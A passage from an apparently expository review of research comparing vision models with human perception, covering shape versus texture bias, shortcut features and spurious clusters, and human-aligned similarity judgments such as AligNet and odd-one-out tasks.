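| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
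| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| DeiT, a transformer trained on labels | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Each shuffled piece keeps its texture, so a network that relied only on texture should keep most of its accuracy on shuffled images. The basic ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy on the 6-by-6 grid, while people kept 76%, but it kept 80% after the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends on local shape and has no inherent texture bias. Training the same architecture with a modern recipe closed about 70% of the gap to people on the shuffled images. Some other networks, such as EfficientNet and MobileNet, did about as badly as the basic ResNet-50.

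Comparisons between the columns are less reliable than they look. By the researchers' measurements, this kind of smoothing removes about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle removes more than four-fifths of the shape. Shuffling also adds sharp edges between the pieces, and some modern training recipes include augmentations that resemble shuffling, which may have prepared those networks for the test.

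Comparing networks with people on the same altered images is safer. In that comparison, the basic ResNet-50 still depended more on texture than people did, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. The network lost 20% of its accuracy after the smoothing, while people lost 2% of theirs.

The features a network relies on also depend on the subject of its training images. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on medical and satellite images. The medical networks relied more on colour than networks trained on everyday photographs did, and the satellite networks relied more on texture than either.

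### Preference and reliance

One test measures which cue a model prefers when cues conflict, and the other measures how much the model relies on a cue. Suppose a badly edited video pairs one colleague's face with another's voice. Most viewers would probably go by the face, but they don't rely on it, since they would easily recognize the same colleague by voice on the telephone. A basic ResNet-50 treats texture similarly. It goes by texture in 78% of conflicts but keeps 80% of its accuracy on ordinary photographs when much of the texture is removed.

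Kim and colleagues add that the shape-bias ratio does not measure how well a model uses either cue. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. Among the self-supervised networks that Hermann and colleagues tested, the rotation network had a much higher shape bias than the supervised network, 32.3% against 21.9%, but it named the shape only slightly more often, in 14.2% of images against 13.5%. Nearly all of the difference in shape bias came from naming the texture less often.

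Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they compressed networks by storing their numbers with fewer bits. Heavier compression raised the networks' shape bias on the cue-conflict images but lowered their accuracy on ordinary photographs.

The replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 classes. People recognize ten of the classes mainly by shape, such as the hourglass, and ten mainly by texture, such as brain coral. The images present each cue in as pure a form as possible, and people agreed much more about what the images showed, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

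The scoring also differs. The model ranks all its classes, and its sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the class that matches that cue. First place scores 1 and hundredth place scores 1/100. Shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, but the separate sensitivities also show whether a model uses both cues well or neither.

By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 has a nearly balanced texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Both sensitivities fell in the compressed networks. Three versions of ResNet-50 trained by self-supervised matching had a significantly stronger shape preference than the baseline, a difference that had not appeared with the cue-conflict images.

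Kim and colleagues also tested three encoders from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and three from DINOv2, each frozen and fitted with a linear classifier. All six had a significant shape preference on the new benchmark. On the cue-conflict images, all three DINOv2 encoders but only one OpenCLIP encoder had a significant shape preference. In both families, encoders that were more sensitive to either cue were also more accurate on ImageNet.

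A texture preference of 0.49 does not mean that ResNet-50 weighs the cues as people do. Kim and colleagues measured whether people could recognize each cue, but not which one they would choose, and a different set of 20 classes could produce a different figure. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing models with one another than with people.

### Does language supervision help?

OpenCLIP, which learned from captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone, both favour shape on the new benchmark, so a model doesn't need captions to do so. Captions may still help, since CLIP came closest to people in the suppression test. But DeiT, a network of the same size that learned from labels, was within three percentage points of CLIP in every column. The two also learned from different images, so it's hard to attribute CLIP's lead to captions.

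In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) added language to the training of small networks on labelled photographs, without changing the images. They gave a frozen language model a description of each class and added a loss term that penalized the network when the similarities between its image embeddings differed from those between the descriptions. This moved the network's choices on cue-conflict images towards shape, as did another version that passed the image features through a frozen piece of a language model. Language can therefore shift the balance between texture and shape without extra photographs, at least in small networks.

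Vision-language models join an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model that answers questions about the picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the original cue-conflict test to a range of them. The models' shape bias was between 53% and 74% when they chose from a list, far above the early CNNs but well below the human 96%. In nine of eleven cases, the model scored within five points of its own encoder, so most of the improvement was already in the encoder.

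The shape bias of one of these models ranged from 49% to 72% depending on how the question was worded. The human figure also depends partly on the instructions. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and identify the texture, their shape bias fell to about 70%.

More recent models still differ from people on a related conflict. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families, including Qwen3.8. Some images combined the coarse light and dark areas of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the object in the coarse pattern 79.5% of the time. No model did so more than 61.0% of the time, and the Gemma models chose the fine detail more often.

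Coarse pattern and shape are related but not identical, since sharp edges are also fine detail. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a finding by Wolff and colleagues that blurring the input to an ordinary classifier reproduces part of the high shape bias of generative models. The figure for humans also depends on how large the image appears, which the researchers could hardly control with participants in 140 countries.

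On the six other conflicts that Gavrikov and Uselis's team tested, the models often differed from one another as much as they differed from people. When a picture of one object had the name of another written across it, people named the pictured object 67.5% of the time. The smallest Qwen3.5 model did so 29% of the time, and the largest did so 97% of the time.

Results with silhouettes are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) tested 26 vision-language models in *BareBones* and attribute the models' loss of accuracy on silhouettes to a dependence on texture. On 1,160 Pokémon (video game characters), GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 79% in colour to 49% in silhouette and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 78% to 23%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at about 27%. Across 16 open models, average accuracy fell from 41% to 6% on one set of ImageNet objects but hardly changed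 on a set of thin objects.

A silhouette removes colour, background and the contours inside the outline as well as texture, so any of these could account for the losses. The images were also at most 200 pixels across. A silhouette lacks much of an object's shape as Geirhos and colleagues define it.

### What remains of the difference

The same CNN architecture can have a shape bias of about 20% or about 80% depending on its training images, so texture bias isn't built into CNNs. Even the texture-biased versions encode shape.

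When local detail and overall form suggest different classes, people still go by the form more often than most models do. Because this difference is predictable, it counts as a category divergence. Its size in current models is uncertain, since the 96% figure for people comes from images with textures that people could barely identify. A better estimate would require testing people and current models on images in which both cues are equally recognizable.

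In most photographs, an object's shape and texture point to the same category, so relying on either gives the same answer. The choice matters for things like drawings, statues and a car wrapped in leopard print. The most shape-biased network that Hermann and colleagues trained identified 30.5% of a set of sketches, against 22.4% for the ordinary version, although it was worse on photographs. Shape is also less useful in satellite images, where fields and residential areas differ mainly in texture. A network that relied on outlines, as people do with cats and clocks, would be worse at telling them apart.

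## Shortcut features and clusters formed for the wrong reason

Besides texture, which is a property of the object, models also rely on cues outside the object, such as a logo in the corner of a photograph, the person holding a fish, or the compression of the image file. Such a cue can lead a model to group the right images together for a reason that doesn't hold for other images.

### Shortcuts and spurious clusters

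*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines spurious correlations and shortcuts relative to a task. Some features of an input are relevant to solving the task as its designer intended. A correlation between any other feature and the right answer is spurious, and a model that bases its decisions on such a correlation is using a shortcut. For example, most photographs of waterbirds show water, so a classifier that has to tell landbirds from waterbirds can do well by using the background, but it will then get a duck on a lawn wrong.

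A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious correlation in its data. Clever Hans behaviour means getting the right answer for the wrong reason and is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' faces. The survey equates this behaviour with using a shortcut, but Kauffmann and colleagues extend the term to encoders that have no labels to predict. For example, an encoder may correctly represent two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar, but only because both have writing on them.

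A spurious cluster is a group of inputs that a model represents as similar because of a feature that is irrelevant to the purpose at hand. The cluster forms in pretraining, before anyone has chosen a task, and it leads to a shortcut only if its feature correlates with the labels of a later task. Suppose an encoder groups photographs by whether they show a person. If anglers pose with salmon but nobody poses with a goldfish, a fish classifier built on that encoder can use the presence of a person as a shortcut. If people appear equally often with every kind of fish, their presence doesn't help the classifier, though the fish may still be hard to tell apart. The cluster is spurious only relative to a purpose, since a program that sorts holiday photographs should group the ones with people.

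Some spurious correlations exist in the world, and others come from how people collected the data. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water, so even a perfect sample would contain that correlation. But if only the waterbird photographs in a dataset carry a photographer's signature, better sampling can remove the correlation.

### How BiLRP explains a similarity score

Kauffmann and colleagues used a method called BiLRP to find out why an encoder treats two images as alike. It starts from the dot product of their embeddings, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results:

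y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) · Φₖ(x′)

Here Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the embedding of image x. An older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), traces one such number back through the network. At each layer it divides the number among the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed, until every pixel has a share. BiLRP does this for both images and multiplies the shares:

BiLRP(y) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

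The symbol ⊗ means that every pixel of one image is paired with every pixel of the other. This gives an enormous number of pairs, so the researchers summed them over pairs of patches and showed only the large sums.

Suppose one X-ray has the embedding (4, 1) and another has (3, 2). Their similarity is 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14. In the first embedding, LRP traces 3 of the 4 to printed text, and the rest of the 4 and all of the 1 to the lungs. In the second, it traces the 3 to text and the 2 to the lungs. Text paired with text then contributes 3 × 3 = 9 to the similarity, lungs with text 1 × 3 = 3, and lungs with lungs 1 × 2 = 2. Almost two thirds of the similarity therefore comes from text that appears on both X-rays.

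BiLRP divides the model's score into shares that depend on the rule used to divide it. It does not show what the model would do without the text, so the researchers also measured accuracy on images where the suspected cue no longer helped. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as heise online's *Smart Hans effect* reported, but the following results are from the 2024 preprint.

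### Text on chest X-rays

The medical test used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions. To imitate the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans of patients were available, Kauffmann and colleagues combined a large set of scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that predates the disease with a GitHub collection of 342 positive and 193 negative scans. They then fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings.

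The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative scans, was 88.6%. It got every NIH scan right. On the GitHub scans, however, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it labelled 40% of the negative scans as COVID-19, or about ten of only 25 in the test set.

BiLRP attributed the similarity between positive scans to text and other annotations on the films. LRP showed that the classifier also treated marks in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. The NIH scans had such marks and made up 94% of the negative training examples. The negative GitHub scans had different marks, so the classifier often misclassified them as positive.

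The training data is also partly responsible for this. Every positive training scan came from GitHub and nearly every negative one from the NIH, so any classifier could improve its accuracy by telling the two sources apart. Kauffmann and colleagues report no results from other encoders on these scans. Their experiment shows that PubMedCLIP made the shortcut easy to learn, but another encoder might have done so too.

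### Trucks and fish

They did compare encoders on ordinary photographs. They fitted linear classifiers for eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish to CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins (a matching method related to SimCLR) and a supervised network, all with the ResNet-50 architecture.

Some of the garbage truck photographs have a text logo in the lower left corner. According to BiLRP, CLIP treated two such photographs as similar because of the logo, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins did so because of the truck. The researchers then pasted a similar logo into all 400 test photographs, so that it no longer helped tell the classes apart. For the fish, they kept only photographs with people in them and reweighted the classes so that the presence of a person no longer indicated particular species. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

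| | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

CLIP's loss on the trucks amounts to 18 photographs. The cause is fairly clear from the kind of error, since 55.1% of CLIP's mistakes were now "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other encoders.

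The fish results are less clear. The supervised network also lost two points, so part of each drop probably comes from the different mix of images. CLIP lost only slightly more, while Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points. More than 70% of the errors with SimCLR and Barlow Twins were predictions of one of the six species most often photographed with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

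The training objectives may explain these flaws. Text and faces often help CLIP match a photograph to its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to match random crops of the same picture. A person in the middle is enough for that, so they can neglect the fish, which is a natural case of feature suppression. A logo in the corner is less useful because many crops leave it out. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the flaws come more from the learning method than from the data. However, CLIP also learned from different images, so this comparison cannot fully separate the effects of method and data.

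### Better pictures and missed defects

In factory inspection, a model has to learn the category "normal" from photographs of faultless products alone. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector called D2Neighbors, which measures the squared pixel-by-pixel distance between a new photograph and its nearest neighbours among the faultless ones. It reports a defect if the distance exceeds a threshold. On five kinds of product, including bottles, pills and toothbrushes, it missed only 4% of defects.

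LRP showed that much of the distance came from the defects, but some came from fine detail all over the picture, such as wood grain and the hairs of a toothbrush. The researchers then replaced the crude method of shrinking the photographs with a better one that smooths out this noise. The distances fell for every product, and many defective ones dropped below the threshold, so the detector now missed 26% of defects.

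The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector built on a pretrained network, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. F1 combines missed defects and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. Blurring all images before training and use raised PatchCore's score under the new resizing to 0.96 and D2Neighbors' score to 0.93.

A correlation with a label can't explain these failures, because the detectors learned without labelled defects. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, had already traced similar failures to the structure of the detectors. They compared how well each one detected defects with how well its explanation matched the defect's location. One detector that relies on distances between images scored 94.7 out of 100 for detecting flawed wood, but its explanations mostly highlighted the wood's stripes instead of its holes. In data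 with very many dimensions, the distances between different pairs of points become nearly equal, so the detector in effect measures how far an image is from the average image. Stripes contribute more to that distance than a few small holes do.

### How downstream tasks inherit a flaw

The formula for the X-ray classifier shows how a flaw passes from an encoder to a task:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + θ

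Here k(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between a new scan and training scan i, and fitting the classifier sets only the weights αᵢ and the constant θ. If the similarities depend heavily on printed text, the score will too, unless the weights cancel the text's contributions. Fitting will favour such weights only if they help classify the labelled examples. A classifier for fractures or pneumonia built on the same encoder would use the same similarities.

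Users can also fine-tune the encoder, or continue its training on their own data. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this removes a flaw learned in the earlier training. The researchers added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, trained a network on the altered dataset, and adapted it to other tasks whose images had no squares. Adding the square to an image still disrupted the adapted networks' answers, though less when every layer had been retrained than when only the last had.

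They explain the persistence with a linear model, in which each training step changes the weights w by a multiple of

(σ(w · x) − y) · x

where x is a training example, y is its label and σ turns the score into a probability. Every change is a multiple of some example, so the weights cannot change in a direction that none of the examples contains. If the new data never include the square, training has no way to correct the response to it.

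Salman and colleagues next put squares on the new training images at random, so the squares predicted nothing. Retraining every layer then removed the flaw, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) were more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, finding that fairly minor changes to the new data can correct an inherited bias, often with little loss of performance. Both corrections depended on data chosen to address a particular bias, so they are little help to a user who doesn't know what the encoder responds to.

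Unplanned flaws also carry over. Salman and colleagues found that a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs associated yellow circles with tennis balls. After they adapted it to a small dataset with no tennis balls, a yellow circle still skewed its answers, whereas a network trained only on the small dataset was unaffected. The original networks were trained with labels, so this is indirect evidence about self-supervised networks.

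### Why held-out tests miss it

Developers usually test a model on part of their data that they held back from training. A cue that predicts the label in the whole collection also predicts it in the held-back part, so a shortcut raises the test score. Fu and colleagues' masked autoencoder would have passed such a test even as it came to rely more on texture.

The X-ray test revealed more than a random one would have, because GitHub scans made up 36% of its negatives but only 6% of the negatives in training. With the training mix, the same classifier would have shown a false positive rate of about 0.06 × 40%, or 2.5%, instead of the reported 14%. Breaking the results down by source exposes the problem but requires a record of the sources. BiLRP doesn't need that record, but someone still has to recognize that the highlighted text is irrelevant.

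### Removing the features that respond to text

Kauffmann and colleagues also tried to repair CLIP itself. They removed the feature maps in one of its early layers that responded most to text. Each feature map is the output of one filter across the whole image. Removing the top five raised accuracy on trucks with the added logo from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original photographs was 85.2%. Removing just one gave only part of the improvement. Removing 20 instead of five lowered accuracy to 81.2% on both sets, presumably because some of those maps also carried useful information.

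They argue for repairing the shared encoder because otherwise users have to fix the same flaw for every task. But they report this repair only for the trucks, which CLIP also represented well. Deleting the features that respond to people would not give SimCLR the fish features it lacks. And an encoder that ignores text would be poor at recognizing shops by their signs.

### Cameras, hospitals and recent encoders

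Newer encoders also form clusters around features that people can hardly see. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders. A linear classifier using the embeddings of CLIP-type models could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had more than 80% of the time, against 17% for guessing. Embeddings also contained information about the camera, even with 95% of the picture covered.

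To see whether this matters, they photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the matching one taken with the other type of camera. One model did so almost perfectly when the wrong candidates also came from the other type, but its success rate fell below 85% when they came from the same type as the given photograph.

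CLIP-type models were the most sensitive to these traces, and self-supervised models were generally the least sensitive. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), the self-supervised model DINO seemed to rely more on the object than a supervised model or a masked autoencoder did. So learning without labels doesn't always make an encoder more sensitive to irrelevant cues.

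Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, attribute the difference to correlations in the training data. Photographs of football, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so traces of the lens help predict the caption. To test this, they assigned a compression setting to each ImageNet class and varied how many of its images had that setting. The stronger the link, the more information about compression the trained networks' embeddings contained, and the worse the networks recognized objects in the original test images. The embeddings also contained more information about resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. Self-supervised encoders don't predict labels or captions, but the traces still help them match two views of the same image.

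In medicine the same kind of cluster forms around hospitals, which differ in how they stain and scan tissue. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders for microscope images of tissue. They took the 50 nearest neighbours of each image and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

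Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. A linear classifier using the embeddings of another, Phikon-v2, identified the hospital 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 assigned an image to the wrong cancer, the closest neighbours responsible for the error came from the same hospital as the image in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

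Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) extended this work to a public benchmark and 20 encoders in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, and found robustness deficits in all of the encoders. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) points out that large and diverse training sets have not solved the problem.

Vision-language models have similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 spurious patterns, and even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before but lowered overall performance.

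### Who decides what is spurious

Suppose a classifier calls every dog on snow a husky. Snow is evidence that a dog is a husky, though it isn't part of what makes it one. If huskies appear in 10% of dog photographs, and snow appears in 60% of husky photographs and 5% of the others, then snow raises the probability of a husky from 10% to 57%. A person guessing the breed of a distant, blurred dog would be right to take the snow into account, but the classifier is wrong to let snow outweigh the dog's appearance when the photograph clearly shows a poodle.

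Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and the machine prints a tag on the film. The tag indicates how severe the disease is, so it is a legitimate cue for predicting how many intensive care beds the hospital will need. It is no use to a doctor who wants a second opinion on the lungs, because it only reflects a judgment the staff had already made. Relying on the tag would also give wrong answers at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

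The definitions differ on whether a background that stays informative after deployment is spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, another survey, calls features spurious because their correlations with the labels tend to change when real-world data shift. By that standard, water is a legitimate cue for a camera that will always watch the same lake. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* still counts the water as spurious if the designer wants the model to identify birds by their own characteristics. Under this second definition, if the designer instead wants to sort birds by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's features are spurious.

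The stability of a correlation is the better guide to when a model will start to fail, but the designer's intention matters more for specification, because someone who asks for waterbirds means a kind of bird. Even at the lake, a model that relies on water will mistake a stray landbird for a waterbird, and that landbird may be what an ornithologist is looking for. Neither definition lets anyone identify spurious features from the training data alone, since the first depends on future conditions and the second on what the designer wants.

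Developers of a shared encoder choose the training method before most users have chosen their tasks. Removing a cue for everyone makes sense when hardly any user could want it, but such cues may be rarer than they seem. For example, Stojnić and colleagues found that networks more sensitive to traces of compression and cameras, which seem safe to remove, were better at detecting AI-generated images.

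They also offer an optional remedy, a single linear layer added after the frozen encoder and trained to hide compression settings from a classifier that tries to predict them. The layer also made a range of encoders less sensitive to other traces, while their accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed the same or rose slightly. It often helped on unusual images such as sketches, though it sometimes made DINOv2, which was less sensitive to begin with, worse. A user who wants to detect generated images can leave the layer out.

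## How closely models match human judgments of similarity and typicality

Each test described so far covered one cue, such as texture, a logo or the traces of a camera. A model could do well on all of them and still organize the world differently from people, for example by placing lizards closer to fruit than to other animals. Researchers look for such differences by comparing human and model judgments across hundreds or thousands of everyday things.

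### The odd-one-out task

When people rate how alike two things are on a scale from 0 to 10, one person's 7 may be another's 5. The odd-one-out task avoids this problem by asking participants to pick which of three pictures differs most from the other two. Their choice also shows which pair they find most alike. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra.

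Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, compared a wide range of image models with people on the odd-one-out task. They used 1.46 million human answers about pictures from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 nameable objects. For each triplet of pictures, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the model's embeddings for each of the three pairs. The model's odd one out is the picture that isn't in the most similar pair. If the similarities were 0.48 for knife and candelabra, 0.45 for table and candelabra and 0.41 for knife and table, the model's odd one out would be the table. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's answer matches the person's, and guessing scores 33%.

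No model can score 100%, because people disagree. If 60% of people pick the table, 30% the knife and 10% the candelabra, a model can do no better than always answering "table", which is right 60% of the time. The highest achievable accuracy is about 67%, calculated from 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets.

### What improves agreement

Models that are better at recognizing objects are barely better at matching human odd-one-out judgments. Across all the models, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.10. The correlation was high on a similar task whose correct answers came from predefined categories instead of from people, so the format of the task doesn't explain the weak correlation.

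Size and architecture made no consistent difference either. Networks with different architectures but the same training objective got similar scores, while copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives got quite different ones. Among the self-supervised methods, SimCLR and another contrastive method matched human judgments better than three methods that don't contrast an image with other images, including Barlow Twins, although those three did better on ImageNet. Training a network to detect rotation gave one of the two worst results. A rotation network had shown a higher shape bias than an ordinary supervised one on the cue-conflict test, so a more human-like preference for one cue doesn't guarantee more human-like similarities overall. Training a model to generate images doesn't seem to help. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a finding that latent diffusion models, a common kind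 of image generator, do no better on odd-one-out tasks than standard ImageNet classifiers.

Training data mattered more. Models trained on captioned images, or on a very large labelled collection owned by Google, generally agreed with people better than models trained on ImageNet. The advantage was clearest after Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues adjusted the embeddings. They multiplied every embedding x by a matrix W, so that the similarity of two images became

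(W xᵢ) · (W xⱼ)

and chose W to fit some of the human answers. They then tested it on objects that they had not used for fitting. All the models trained on captions or on Google's collection reached between 60% and 61.5%. The same matrices also improved agreement in two other experiments, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones lay close together.

Like a linear classifier, the matrix can only reweight what an embedding already contains, so much of the information behind human judgments was already in these models, but with the wrong weights for matching those judgments. The right weights were learned from hundreds of thousands of human answers. Training on more images did not supply them, since models trained on captioned collections of 400 million to 6.6 billion images agreed with people about equally well.

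Agreement with human judgments also depended on the kind of object. The models represented food and animals well but were worse at sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. Models trained on ImageNet had particular trouble with sport, but models trained on captions did much better. A plausible reason is that objects such as rackets and running shoes are related more by use than by appearance, and captions often include the use.

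### AligNet

A matrix leaves the network unchanged, and retraining the whole network would take far more human answers than anyone has collected. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues therefore trained one model to reproduce human answers, then used its answers to train other models. They call the resulting dataset AligNet.

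The teacher was SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. An adjustment like the one above, fitted to a larger set of THINGS answers, raised SigLIP's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%. The researchers fitted the adjustment to estimated probabilities for the three pairs, such as 70%, 20% and 10%, so that the teacher would also reflect which triplets people find hard.

The teacher then judged ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs. Three photographs drawn at random would mostly show three unrelated things, so the researchers sorted the photographs into 500 clusters by the teacher's embeddings and drew two from one cluster and the third from another. Finally, they trained a range of other models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. For each triplet the loss was

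loss = Σ p · ln(p / q)

where the sum runs over the three pairs, p is the teacher's probability that a pair is the most alike, and q is the student's. The loss is zero when the two agree exactly. An extra penalty kept the students' weights close to their original values, so that they would not lose what they had already learned.

To test the students, the researchers had 473 people judge new triplets at three levels of abstraction, five to a triplet. The table shows how often the models' answers matched the majority of the five, and how often one person's answer matched the majority of the other four.

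| Photographs in the triplet | Models before | Models after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the training, the models were already good at telling categories apart. Supervised classifiers, which had learned from labels for exactly these ImageNet categories, did best. These classifiers did far worse when the three photographs came from different categories. One scored 36%, barely better than guessing, while DINOv2, which learned without labels, scored 57%.

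The training objectives help explain this weakness. A classifier's loss depends only on the probability it gives the right class, so it doesn't reward a network for representing dogs as closer to fish than to lorries. A contrastive loss similarly doesn't reward this once the encoder can tell the images apart. One of the classifiers represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits that resembled them in texture, colour or background. After the training on AligNet, it represented lizards as close to other animals.

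### How a model can pass the human ceiling

On triplets from three different categories, the students agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. This is possible because a majority is more predictable than any one person. Suppose that on one triplet each person has a 60% chance of picking one picture and a 40% chance of picking another. A model that always picks the first picture will match the majority of five people 68% of the time, while one person will match the majority of the other four only 53% of the time, with ties broken at random.

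So a score above the ceiling means that the model predicts the majority choice better than a randomly chosen participant does. Scoring against the majority also hides disagreement, since an answer that matches three of the five participants counts as fully correct. The THINGS ceiling of about 67% is different because each answer comes from one person, so even a model that always picked the most common answer could not exceed it. The teacher model scored five points below that ceiling.

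The students did become better at reflecting disagreement. People take longer over triplets they are unsure about, and a model's uncertainty is high when its three similarities are nearly equal. For triplets from three different categories, the correlation between people's response times and the models' uncertainty was at most 0.18 before training and about 0.5 afterwards.

The student models still scored below the human level when all three photographs came from one category. The teacher model had been trained on people's choices among three different objects, with only one picture of each object, so its training data included no choices among three dogs, for example.

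Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also gave the triplets to two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did about as well as the stronger image models had done before the training, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the students. Learning language had not given these models the human ordering of broad categories, at least as this test measures it.

Training models to have more human-like similarities often helped with other tasks. It improved the accuracy of classifiers fitted with a single labelled example per class in 32 of 40 comparisons. If the one example of "animal" is a lizard, it helps if the model places lizards near other animals. The researchers add that people's similarity judgments vary with context and culture, which AligNet does not account for.

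### Learning from eight broad categories

AligNet adds the broad distinctions to a network that has already learned the fine ones. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) taught networks only the broad ones. They took an existing network's embeddings of ImageNet photographs and found the direction in which the embeddings varied most. They split the photographs at the median along this direction to get two classes, then split them along the next direction to get four, and along a third to get eight. They then trained networks from scratch to predict these classes.

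Researchers compared networks with brains by measuring how much each one's responses to every pair of pictures differed, then correlating the two sets of differences. The brain data came from scans of eight people and from electrodes in two macaques. In the regions that handle high-level vision, networks trained on as few as eight classes correlated with the brain data at least as well as an otherwise identical network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

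The advantage was greater for human similarity judgments, which came from the THINGS answers. A network trained on eight classes derived from CLIP agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network did on 82% of the objects. It also agreed better overall than every pretrained model in the comparison, including much larger ones. Even when trained on about 1% of the photographs, networks with broad classes beat the 1,000-class network trained on all of them. These scores are correlations, so they can't be compared directly with the odd-one-out accuracies above.

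The choice of classes also matters. When Mehta and Bonner derived the classes from raw pixels, which vary mainly in things like brightness and contrast, the networks resembled the brain less than an untrained network did. They also divided the photographs by distinctions a person might choose: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on the resulting eight classes matched the 1,000-class network on the brain scans and beat it on similarity judgments.

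Classes derived from DINOv3, which learned without labels, gave similar results, so people don't have to supply the categories, either directly or through CLIP's captions. Broad distinctions that matter to people are therefore already among the main ways in which DINOv3's embeddings vary, and training a network only on these distinctions gives them more weight. The drawback is that the eight-class task doesn't require a network to tell one breed of dog from another. Mehta and Bonner suggest that future networks could learn broad distinctions first and finer ones later.

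### Categories and typicality in language models

Psychologists have collected judgments about words for much longer than about photographs. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitized three classic studies from the 1970s, two of them by Rosch, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They compared the human data with the embeddings of more than 40 language models, ranging from about 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They could test only open models because they needed access to the embeddings.

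The first test was whether the models group the items as people do. The k-means algorithm sorted the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, putting each item in the cluster whose average was closest. The measure of agreement was adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when the two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. The models averaged about 0.55, well above chance but far from a perfect match. BERT, a masked-prediction model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

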